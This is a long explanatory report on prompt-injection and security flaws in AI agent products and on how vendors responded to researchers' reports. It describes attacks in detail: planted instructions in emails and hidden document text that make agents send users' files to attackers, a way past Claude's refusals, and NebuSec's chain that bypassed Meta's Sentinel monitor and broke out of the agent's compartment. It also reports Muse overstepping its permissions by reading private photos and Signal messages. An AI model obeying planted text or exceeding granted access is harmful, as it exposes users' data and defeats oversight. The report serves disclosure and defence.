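Custom GPTs could also leak their builders' hidden instructions and uploaded files. Soon after the launch, Jiahao Yu and colleagues at Northwestern University tested more than 200 of them by typing requests designed to extract both. They obtained the instructions in 97% of cases and the files in 100%. Because the tests came after the launch, they don't show what OpenAI knew at the time. However, OpenAI could have run the same tests beforehand, since the attacks needed no special access.

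### ChatGPT Atlas

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) described it as a step towards "a true super-assistant". In agent mode, ChatGPT could open pages, click and type, including on websites where the user was logged in.

OpenAI's launch post warned that its safeguards did not eliminate every risk and that users should monitor what ChatGPT did in agent mode. Willison concluded that the main defence seemed to be a user who watched the agent carefully at all times. For details about prompt injection, the post mostly referred readers to a technical document that OpenAI had published in July for an earlier product. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) called this lack of detail the biggest complaint about the launch.

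A day later, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave a fuller statement in a post on X. He called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". According to Fortune (2025), Stuckey said OpenAI had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. He also said users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts, and that a "Watch Mode" would keep them alert while the agent worked on sensitive sites. By 23 October several people had posted examples of successful attacks on Atlas.

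In December, OpenAI went further in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), comparing prompt injection to online scams and writing that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company also described training a language model to find new attacks, rewarding it when an attack worked. Before committing to an attack, this model can try a draft on a simulated copy of the browser agent, study a complete record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times. Outside attackers don't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI some advantage.

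In one attack the system found, the attacker sends the user an email with planted instructions. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, follows the instructions, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used the attacks it found to retrain the agent and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

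The December post is only partial evidence of what OpenAI knew in October. The company wrote that it had been building defences against attacks on browser agents since long before the launch, so it released Atlas with a documented weakness. But OpenAI described the attacks behind the December update as recent discoveries, and did not say that any of them dated from before the release. Reporters treated the statement as a larger admission. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that it raised the question of whether agents could ever operate safely across the open web. Stuckey had conceded most of this less formally two months earlier. OpenAI has since deprecated Atlas.

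### Antigravity and Windows 11

Google released Antigravity, a coding tool, in November 2025. Its public list of known issues for the tool included data theft through planted instructions. A week after the release, PromptArmor showed that hidden text in an online programming guide could make the tool's agent collect credentials from the user's project and send them to an outside site. PromptArmor skipped the usual private report because Google had already indicated that it knew of the risk.

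A list of known issues is unusually strong evidence that a company knew of a weakness, because the company has identified the harm and named the product it affects. It doesn't establish that Google knew the exact method PromptArmor used.

Microsoft gave an even blunter warning the same month about agent features in Windows 11. Its support page said that hostile text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions, and that the agent might then leak data or install malware. Microsoft advised people to turn the features on only if they understood the security implications. The features were experimental and off by default, so people who left them off ran no risk from them. This makes the warning easier to defend than one about a product that its maker is urging everyone to try.

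### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic released on 12 January 2026, is the clearest case of a product released with a flaw that had already been reported. Eleven weeks earlier, Rehberger had reported the same way to steal data in another Anthropic product.

In September 2025 Anthropic let its Claude chatbot run programs on the company's servers to produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. Anthropic warned on its support page from the start that the feature "may put your data at risk" (Edwards, 2025, *Claude’s new AI file creation feature ships with deep security risks*). On certain plans, the programs had network access by default, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. A sandbox limited them to a short list of approved sites.

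The default setting was called "Package managers only", after the services from which programmers download standard components. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the name was misleading because the first address on the list of allowed addresses was Anthropic's own, which outside programs use to reach Claude. That address also accepts uploaded files and stores them in whichever account the uploader's key belongs to.

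In Rehberger's attack, the victim asks Claude to analyse a document that contains planted text. Claude follows that text, saves the victim's last conversation as a file, and runs a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic with the attacker's key. The sandbox allows the upload because the address is on its list of allowed addresses. The file, which can be up to 30 megabytes, then appears in the attacker's account. The first attempt worked, but Claude then began refusing because the key in the text looked suspicious. The refusals stopped when Rehberger surrounded the harmful lines with plenty of harmless code.

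Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles flaw reports for companies. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, saying it considered this a model safety problem. Rehberger objected that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. Rehberger had also suggested fixing the flaw by having the sandbox ensure that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

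Ten weeks after that reversal, Anthropic launched Cowork. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) described it as a simpler way for "anyone—not just developers" to use Claude as programmers already did. Users give Claude access to a folder on their computer, where it can read, change and create files, for example to sort downloads, list expenses from screenshots or draft a report from scattered notes. Under the heading "Stay in control", Anthropic promised that Claude would ask before taking any significant action. The same section warned of prompt injection, defined as attempts to change Claude's plans through content it might encounter online. Anthropic said it had built sophisticated defences but that securing agents was still an active area of development, and it recommended precautions.

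PromptArmor published its demonstration two days later. In it, a hypothetical victim connects a folder of property files to Cowork and uploads a Word document that supposedly teaches Claude how to analyse them. The document hides instructions in white, one-point type with tightly spaced lines. When the victim asks for the analysis, Claude uploads the largest file in the folder, a loan estimate, to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the file, which includes financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. PromptArmor notes that no step of the theft needed human approval.

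That demonstration used Claude Haiku, which resists planted instructions less well than Anthropic's larger models. In a separate test, PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records by the same route, using a malicious guide for software developers.

*Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (Security Boulevard, 2026) and *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) wrongly place the original flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Rehberger found it in the Claude chatbot. This matters to what Anthropic knew because Cowork used a different sandbox. The chatbot ran its programs in a container on Anthropic's servers, whereas Cowork at first ran them in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on the user's own computer. Anthropic had therefore built a new sandbox, which held the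 user's own files, and left the same gap in it.

Anthropic later gave its account of the flaw in *How we contain Claude across products*. Cowork could not work without reaching Anthropic's address, so that address had to stay on the approved list. The filter checked where a request was going but not whose key it carried. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. To fix the flaw, they added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries the key issued for that session. Rehberger had proposed a very similar fix in October.

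The engineers described this as a risk they had "missed" and credited a third party with disclosing it, without mentioning the October report. "Missed" may be an honest description for the people who designed Cowork's filter, who might never have seen a report about the chatbot. But it doesn't describe the company, which had acknowledged the report in writing before the launch.

Anthropic's account gives no date for the fix. On 16 January, Apostol reported that the company had confirmed plans to update the virtual machine. That same day, Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers paying $20 a month. Until then, it had been limited to those paying at least $100. Anthropic extended access to business plans on 23 January and to Windows users on 10 February. The first of these expansions probably came before the fix, though the dates don't prove it.

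### Where the warnings appeared

| Release | Where the company warned users | Highest grade of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | In the announcement | Documented weakness at the announcement, reported flaw by the wider release in May |
| Custom GPTs, November 2023 | The announcement assured users that builders would not see their chats | Reported flaw |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | In general terms in the announcement, more fully on X the next day | Documented weakness |
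| Antigravity, November 2025 | In a public list of known issues and a notice on first opening the tool | Documented weakness |
| Windows 11 agent features, November 2025 | On a support page | Documented weakness |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | In general terms in the announcement, with specific precautions on a help page | Reported flaw |

When OpenAI and Anthropic launched their agents, both acknowledged prompt injection and said in their announcements that some risk remained. They put the advice that would have made the products less attractive on other pages.

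Anthropic's help page for Cowork conflicts with its announcement of the product. The help page advised users not to give Claude access to sensitive files "like financial documents", a line Willison (2026) quoted on launch day in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*. But the announcement had suggested using Cowork to compile a list of expenses. PromptArmor pointed out a similar tension between this advice and the encouragement to let Cowork organise a desktop, where many people keep sensitive files.

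The announcement also described the danger too narrowly. A reader told that attacks come through internet content might reasonably have been less careful when working only with files on their own computer, but the planted text in PromptArmor's test was in a Word document that the user had chosen to upload. A reader who relied on the promise that Claude would ask before any significant action would not have expected it to send a loan document to a stranger's account without asking.

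OpenAI's pages on Atlas show a milder version of the same conflict. In its launch post, OpenAI advertised an assistant that understands the user's world. In December, it advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to review their email and do whatever is needed. An assistant that knows less about its user and needs narrower instructions is safer, but less like the one OpenAI advertised.

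### Can users act on a warning?

A company that warns its customers can argue that it has been honest and that adults may decide for themselves. Willison accepts much of this argument and thinks Anthropic was honest about Cowork, since no company can promise that nobody will get past its filters. Cowork was also a research preview, and its first users already paid a lot for Claude. Someone who uses an agent to sort holiday photographs has little to lose, and it would be odd to deny them the product because another customer uses it on a folder of bank statements.

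Some of the advice gives users a real choice. If a user connects Cowork only to a folder with nothing private in it, an attacker can't get private data from that folder, however well they write the planted text. Running a browser agent while logged out works the same way. Both precautions remove the private data from the lethal trifecta, and neither requires the user to understand prompt injection.

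Anthropic advised users on its help page to monitor Claude "for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to people who are not programmers, and PromptArmor agreed, quoting his objection in its report. Margaret Cunningham, a vice president at the security company Darktrace, told Apostol that people with technical skills know how to isolate an agent and may recognise dangerous patterns, but that Cowork's intended customers usually don't.

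The details of the attack suggest that skill would not have helped much either. The planted text was practically invisible. The upload appeared on the screen as another command Claude was running, and users had to expand that line to see that it sent a request to Anthropic, Claude's maker. The only sign of the attack in the request was that the key belonged to someone else, and few people, even programmers, would recognise their own key on sight.

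Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, most of them programmers, approved about 93% of permission requests. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions for a task, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the researchers repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. If an employee of an AI company can miss such a step, an office worker is unlikely to notice one that Claude takes in the background.

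In the same account, Anthropic's engineers wrote that they put Cowork in a virtual machine with fixed limits because a worker without technical training should not be expected to judge the commands an agent runs. That is a sound reason for the design, but it conflicts with the help page, which asked the same workers to notice what the limits had failed to stop.

OpenAI's advice to give narrow instructions has a related weakness. The company accurately acknowledged that specific instructions make attacks harder without eliminating the risk. In its own example of a successful attack, the user made a narrow request, for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent a resignation instead.

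A general warning is also no substitute for disclosing a particular flaw. Anthropic told Cowork's first users that prompt injection was possible. But neither the announcement nor the help page's list of precautions mentioned that planted text could make Cowork send their files out through Anthropic's own address, although Anthropic had accepted a report of that route in October. Companies often have a good reason not to describe an open flaw, because doing so helps attackers. That reason was weak here, since Rehberger had already published the method, apart from the exact text of the attack. Customers who knew only the general warning therefore had less information when deciding whether to use Cowork than an attacker who read security blogs.

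Anthropic has since revised its advice. As of November 2026, *Use Claude Cowork safely* lists several layers of protection, including classifiers that scan the content Claude reads, and states that the chances of an attack are still "non-zero". Users no longer have to check each command. Anthropic still lists monitoring for suspicious actions among its precautions, and asks users to look for broader signs of trouble, such as Claude opening files they hadn't mentioned. It also tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

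Cowork's tasks now run on Anthropic's servers, and users can schedule them for times when their computer is off. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can watch those tasks as they happen, and recommends keeping sensitive data out of them and reviewing the results afterwards. But an attacker may already have the files by the time a user discovers that a task went wrong.

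## What happened when Meta launched Muse?

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Reporters have since obtained internal posts in which Meta's employees described problems with the agent, so readers can compare the company's claims with what its staff were writing at the time.

Users text Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate a lower bill and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta promised in *Introducing Muse* (2026), its announcement for the general public, that anyone could use it without technical experience. The basic version is free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

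Muse combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta by design. It holds private data, reads web pages and mail from strangers, and can send messages and payments. Meta's security had also failed that spring, when thieves used its support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts.

Katie Paul of Reuters reported on launch day that Meta had put off a release in April to make Muse more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told her the extra work had let the company "hit the minimum bar we needed to". Any standard for release is a minimum, though the phrase sounds grudging. NDTV's version of the story, *Meta's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, explains that the requirements covered safety, security, privacy and the model's performance. Neither version lists the requirements, so readers can't judge how high the bar was.

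### The protected machine in the cloud

On the day of the launch, Meta published a long technical post, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, assumed that the model would make mistakes and that attackers would sometimes reach it through the data it reads, so the rest of the system had to limit the damage. David C had recommended much the same approach in the NCSC's post.

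Each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud that holds their data and their logins for connected services. Inside that machine, the agent runs in a closed compartment that Meta calls a runtime cell. A program with administrator privileges inside the cell has only ordinary user privileges outside it, and the cell blocks some requests that programs normally make to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

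The logins are stored outside the cell. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that when Muse needs a login, a process called Sentinel inserts the real credential as the request leaves the machine. Muse can therefore use an account without holding the password. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't trick it into revealing the password, but might still get it to misuse the account.

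Sentinel also controls what may leave the machine. It compares each outgoing action with the permissions the user has already given, and asks the user if none applies, according to SiliconANGLE. It can also block an action. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step start approving without thinking, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed. This is sensible given how readily Claude Code's users approved requests, but it may also let a hijacked agent do any of those lower-risk tasks without the user knowing.

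Separate classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, and Meta trained the model to recognise such attacks. Muse so combines several of the usual defences, and the strongest of them don't depend on the model's judgement.

Before the launch, Meta ran a private bug bounty, and on launch day it opened the programme to everyone. The maximum payment was $300,000, or $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. The $130,000 limit is far above the $6,000 that Atlassian paid for a flaw in Rovo, but Meta's figures are maximums and don't show what researchers received.

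Sheasha wrote that "Muse can and will still make mistakes", but that the safety systems should make them rarer and less harmful. The public announcement doesn't say this or mention prompt injection. In it, Meta claimed protections "that no other agent provides" and promised that "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it". The National (2026) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called Muse safe, secure and private.

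At launch, Muse did not keep users' data private from Meta, so users had to trust the company with whatever they put into it. Meta promised to introduce a version later in the year in which only the user holds the encryption key, "so not even Meta can access it".

### What employees knew

Employees were still reporting serious problems in the week of the launch. According to one internal post that Paul saw, someone asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. NDTV's version of the story also mentions reports that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission. Meta didn't comment on these incidents.

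Other posts described the ordinary problems of an unfinished product. Muse stopped watching for tickets after about 15 minutes, and Meta's chief technology officer kept getting logged out. One employee was delighted, though, and called Muse "the third participant" on a honeymoon in Indonesia.

Employees use the testing group to report faults, so its posts can't show how often Muse failed. The iCloud report still matters because it described the failure that the announcement had most clearly promised to prevent. Meta's own staff had recorded the agent going beyond the access it was supposed to have, so Meta released Muse with a documented weakness. Anthropic released Claude Cowork without fixing its vulnerability to a specific attack that had already been reported, but the public evidence doesn't show that Meta did the same with Muse.

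Meta had come close to a more serious failure. *Meta Rushed to Fix 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported on 5 October that Meta's engineers had found several ways to break out of Muse's virtual machines in the weeks before the launch. Someone who escapes from a virtual machine reaches the computer that runs it and may then reach other customers' machines or the company's own network. At least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases. Several were in the Linux software that Meta used to run the machines, and one was related to a flaw made public in July.

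The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and several teams worked nights and weekends on it. Three infrastructure executives wrote in an internal post that the work started on 27 August and had lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out twelve days after the work started, so some of the work probably continued after the launch. The work also included general measures, such as restricting which network addresses the machines could contact, so the known escapes may all have been closed by launch day.

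An anonymous Meta employee told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. One person's account of what colleagues believe is weak evidence, but Koebler also saw internal documents confirming that Meta was in a hurry. As Koebler acknowledges, a security push before a big launch isn't unusual, and a careful company should find and fix such flaws before release. But Meta advertised each user's machine as "contained so no one else's agent can reach it" less than two weeks after its engineers began an emergency effort to strengthen that containment.

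### Two flaws in September

On 17 September Meta released a Mac version of Muse, which can read local files, messages, notes and calendars if the user allows it. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a security researcher and former US National Security Agency employee, published a zero-day in the app. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes public, or that attackers exploit, before the maker has a fix.

Wardle's attack starts with a malicious program already running on the victim's Mac. The program changes a hidden setting so that Muse sends the user's dictation to the attacker's server instead of Meta's. Muse sends the user's login token along with the dictation, and an attacker with that token can control the agent. Wardle used it to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and to start a Bluetooth scan on the phone.

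David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs objected that this was not a remote attack, since the attacker needed to already have a program on the computer. Wardle replied that criminals often get one there by tricking people into pasting a command. Singleton was right that the attack was not remote, but the flaw still increased what such a program could do. Without any special permission from macOS, the program could take over Muse and reach whatever the user had allowed Muse to reach, including another device.

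The advertised protections did not cover the flaw, because the attacker took over an app on the user's own computer and did not need to break into the machine in the cloud. Meta fixed the flaw within a day by removing the setting. *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described it as unpatched on 22 September, but Columbus reported the fix later that day.

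On 25 September The Information, a technology news site, reported another flaw, citing an internal Meta incident report. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) relayed the story, so the two outlets count as one source. An outside researcher had found that an attacker could access a user's virtual machine, which contains emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five levels and a rating it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. The company was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse in response. Reuters gives no date for a repair.

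These were almost certainly different flaws. Wardle announced the Mac flaw, whereas the researcher in The Information's report told Meta through the bug bounty, and that flaw was still secret when the report appeared. The Mac attack began on the victim's computer, while the incident report described access to the machine in Meta's cloud. The flaw in the incident report was probably also separate from the escapes that Meta's engineers had found before the launch, because those let someone break out of a virtual machine, and because an outsider reported this one.

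The incident report undermines Meta's claims more than Wardle's discovery does, because the flaw was in the protections that Meta had advertised. A clearer warning would not have helped much. It might lead users to give Muse less data, but they can't repair the security boundary around a machine that Meta runs.

### Shared chats and borrowed permissions

In October, without having to break into anything, researchers at the security company Claroc opened more than 6,800 conversations that users had shared from Muse. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) lists loan applications, bank transactions and company revenue documents among the contents.

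When a user shared a chat, Muse created a web address containing the chat's title and a random string of characters, presumably so that strangers couldn't guess it. But Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Meta Muse* that Muse put this information in the name of the site. Before opening a page, a browser has to look up the site's name in the internet's directory, and some companies keep searchable records of these lookups. The records usually reveal only which site someone visited, but for Muse they also contained the secret part of the address, which the researchers wrote took "one query" to find.

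This failure resembled the exposures of shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations a year earlier, except that the addresses leaked through directory records instead of a search engine. The leak happened outside the virtual machine, because the user had asked Muse to make a copy available elsewhere. A user who had read Zuckerberg's claim that Meta built Muse "from the ground up for privacy and security" would hardly have expected that distinction to matter. Washenko (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, that Meta had switched sharing off. Switching it off could not recall copies that others had already made.

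The research firm Sensor Tower counted 2.5 million downloads of Muse in its first 13 days. Paul (2026) reported in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* that the total had passed 10 million by 18 November. According to Meta, about a quarter of people with accounts use Muse each day.

The same article made more of the internal complaints public. Paul had reviewed more than two dozen posts about things Muse had done without being asked. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected to the agent. Paul then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit, to find out how Muse could have read the message.

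Muse read Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. The encryption protects messages on their way between phones, but the recipient's phone has to show them in readable form. On an Android phone, Muse read them from the notifications, which it had permission to see. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility settings. In both cases, Muse bypassed the tool that lets users choose which apps to connect.

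A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. The employee was sure she had granted none for Signal. Both accounts can be true, because someone who lets an app see notifications may not realise that it can then read the text of every private message. But a colleague of hers had found that Muse had the notification permission by default, which seems to contradict Roberts's claim that people grant permissions explicitly.

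These permissions were outside the protected cloud machine, but they contradicted what most users would expect when they choose which apps Muse can access. Paul's tests indicated that Muse could still read Signal messages when the story appeared on 18 November. Apple changed its operating system that week to give people more control over agents, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

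Other employees feared that Muse was mixing up users' accounts. One, who used it to follow the weather and tides for fishing, got a message from Muse with two bank balances, although he had never told it about a bank. Roberts said many such messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

An invented balance makes Muse unreliable, while a real one would mean that the separation between users had failed. Only Meta has the records that could show which it was. Roberts also called the examples "isolated incidents", which may be accurate but isn't very reassuring. If each of the 10 million downloads was a different user, a fault that affected one user in 10,000 would affect 1,000 people.

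### NebuSec's attack on the cloud machine

On 20 November the security company NebuSec published the most thorough public test of Muse's design. Its researchers combined three flaws, and the attack began with a web page. Cornelißen describes the steps:

1. Muse opens the attacker's page in its built-in browser and exports it, for instance as a PDF. A flaw in the browser lets the page run the attacker's code inside the agent's cell.
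2. The code sends the user's chats and Muse's stored memories to an outside server. Sentinel misclassifies these requests and lets them through without asking the user.
3. The code exploits a flaw in the Linux kernel, which the cell shares with the rest of the virtual machine. It breaks out of the cell and takes full control of the machine, including the stored logins, the user's files and Sentinel itself. The attacker's traffic no longer has to pass Sentinel at all.

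The researchers could also change the chats and memories. This may be worse than reading them, because the memories affect what Muse does later.

All three flaws were inside the advertised protections. None required planted instructions, because the page attacked the browser rather than the model, so training the model to recognise prompt injection would not have stopped the attack. Agents still have all the older weaknesses of the software they use, and every program that opens an untrusted file gives an attacker another way in.

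NebuSec said that the attack had affected no real users and that Meta had fixed the flaws before publication, as The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) also reported. Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes by 22 November. NebuSec's statement is still fairly good evidence of the fixes, because a company that had just embarrassed Meta had little reason to say Meta had fixed the flaws if it hadn't.

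NebuSec never broke out of the virtual machine to reach another user's machine or the host computer, which the flaws that alarmed Meta in August could have allowed. Cornelißen criticises the placement of Sentinel, which ran on the same virtual machine as the agent and so was compromised along with it. A checkpoint outside the machine would have been harder to get around. When Meta described in its announcement how Sentinel keeps users safe, it mentioned that Sentinel ran on the agent's machine.

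### Did the claims outrun the evidence?

There is a good case that Meta was more careful than most of its competitors. It delayed Muse by about five months and hired the founders of Virtue AI, an AI security company, as Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June. It published enough about the design for outsiders to test particular claims and offered them a lot of money to do so. The design also did some of what Sheasha had said it would. NebuSec needed a chain of flaws to take over one user's machine, and could not go further. No published account confirms that a criminal stole data through Muse.

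The public announcement is much harder to defend. Meta's promises there were specific enough to compare with what happened:

| What Meta promised | What came out later |
|---|---|
| Nobody else's agent can reach a user's machine | The boundary held against NebuSec, but another researcher had found a way for an attacker into a user's machine |
| Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval | NebuSec got chats past Sentinel through a classification error, then bypassed it entirely |
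| Muse can't see passwords | None of the reports shows the agent seeing one, but NebuSec reached the stored logins by taking over the machine |
| People choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets | Muse read Signal messages through general permissions on Android and macOS |

No one seems to have known about Sentinel's classification error in September, so a defender of Meta could reasonably say that every product has bugs and that readers take a description of a design to mean how it should work. That defense is less convincing for users' control over access, because employees were reporting in launch week that Muse had gone beyond what they had allowed.

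The claim that no other agent offered such protections was also hard to check. Claude Cowork had already run in a virtual machine, and PromptArmor had still got files out of it. Meta's combination of measures may well have been new, but that would not show that it worked.

A larger problem is that Meta advertised the cloud virtual machine's protections as if they covered the whole product. Sheasha's post described the system at launch. Nine days later, Meta added the Mac app, which had access to people's messages and files. The most clearly documented exposures of real users' information happened through shared links and device permissions, which the virtual machine could not control. A customer deciding whether to connect a bank account needed to know about the risks from links and permissions at least as much as about the virtual machine's design.

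Sheasha's more modest claim, that Muse would make mistakes and that the design would limit the damage, fits the evidence much better. Meta could have said this in its public announcement. Paul reports that Zuckerberg has instead cited Muse's protections to argue against industry-wide safety standards, on the grounds that companies already have reasons to build safe products. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and under its terms of service, users are responsible for what the agent does.

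## What do companies do when outsiders report a flaw?

Superhuman disabled its vulnerable features on the first working day after PromptArmor's report, while Cline did not answer a researcher's warning for more than five weeks. AI companies have mostly adopted the routine that software companies used for such reports long before language models were products. But it suits AI products badly, which sometimes gives companies a reason to reject a report.

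### The routine for ordinary software

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and waits, often 90 days, before publishing the details so that the maker can fix it first. The maker's engineers reproduce the failure by following the researcher's steps, then rate its severity, correct the code and release a new version. Without a deadline, a company could keep the report secret for years while criminals found the same flaw.

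Many flaws also receive a CVE number in the public catalogue. In a typical notice, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists the affected versions of its coding assistant's plugins, names the release that fixes the flaws, and thanks Wiz, the security company it worked with on them. Customers can then check whether they have an affected version, and other researchers can compare the old and new versions to see whether the fix works.

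A company with a bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. It publishes rules on which products and kinds of flaw qualify, and it normally pays only the first person to report each flaw. Many companies use a service such as HackerOne to receive the reports, and the service's staff may sort them before the company's engineers see any.

### Where AI products don't fit

A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so an attack that worked for the researcher may fail for the engineer checking it. For this reason, Yang, Zeng and colleagues submitted each hostile query ten times in their study, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026). Unless the application's developer could confirm a leak, they counted it only if consistent text came back at least seven times.

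Engineers can also mistake a failed attack for a repaired flaw. In July 2024, the planted text Rehberger had been using against ChatGPT stopped working. He found a way around the obstacle, and the theft worked again.

A reported flaw may also have no faulty line of code behind it. OpenAI gives this reason in its bounty policy, writing that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted by Yang and colleagues). That fairly describes a model's tendency to follow text that an attacker has planted. But to steal data, the attacker also needs a way to send it out, and this is often ordinary code that an engineer can correct in an afternoon.

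In *Amazon Q Developer*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger described a flaw in Amazon's coding agent of that name. The agent asked for permission before running most commands, but not before running those its programmers had listed as read-only. One of these, a command for finding files, can also start other programs, so text planted by an attacker could get the agent to run anything on the developer's computer. As far as Rehberger could tell from the new code, Amazon moved the command to a different list, so the agent now has to ask the user before running it. The change did not make the underlying model any harder to fool with planted text.

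A weakness in a model can also affect every product built on it. Several models read text as instructions even when it is written in characters that a computer stores but doesn't display. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* dates the first report of this to Google to 22 February 2024. Google accepted it as a valid bug. Eighteen months after that report, Google's Gemini-based coding agent, Jules, still followed instructions hidden this way.

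Amazon Q had the same problem because it used Anthropic's models. Rehberger understood that Anthropic did not intend to change the models' behaviour, so each company building on them had to remove the hidden characters itself. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* names OpenAI as the only vendor known to have dealt with the problem centrally. A researcher who reports a flaw of this kind may have to write to a dozen companies, each of which can reasonably say that another is responsible for fixing it.

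Companies repair many AI products on their own servers. Customers then have nothing to install, as with EchoLeak, but outsiders have no new version to examine. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger describes reporting a flaw in Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser. OpenAI fixed it within weeks, but Rehberger could not say what the company had changed.

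### Twenty-nine posts in August 2025

Rehberger's August 2025 series is the best evidence of how companies respond, because one person sent similar reports to many of them in the same few months. In its introduction, *The Month of AI Bugs* (Embrace The Red, 2025), Rehberger wrote that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws and that the series would also expose vendors that did not respond.

Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, of which 27 cover 15 products and two are general. By the time the posts appeared, the makers of at least five products (Amp, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q and Amazon's Kiro) had fixed the reported flaws. Flaws in Cline were still open at least 90 days after they were reported, and flaws in ChatGPT, Devin and OpenHands were still open after more than 120 days. Jules also reaches 90 days if the count starts with the 2024 report about Gemini.

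| Product | Reported | State when Rehberger published |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, running commands | 4 July 2025 | Fixed on 17 July |
| Kiro | 15 July 2025 | Fixed by 5 August |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2025 | Fixed in the August update |
| Jules, hidden text | 26 May 2025 | Open after 81 days |
| Manus | 1 June 2025 | Unclear after 12 weeks |
| Cline | 29 May 2025 | Open after 90 days |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Open after more than 120 days |
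| OpenHands | 13 March 2025 | Open after 148 days |
| ChatGPT, stolen chat history | October 2024 | No news of a fix after nine months |

Microsoft's response to a flaw in GitHub Copilot came closest to standard practice. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how planted text could switch the agent into a mode where it stopped asking for permission. Microsoft reproduced the attack, asked for more examples, and told Rehberger, who had reported the flaw, that it was already tracking the problem. It released a fix with a CVE about six weeks after the report.

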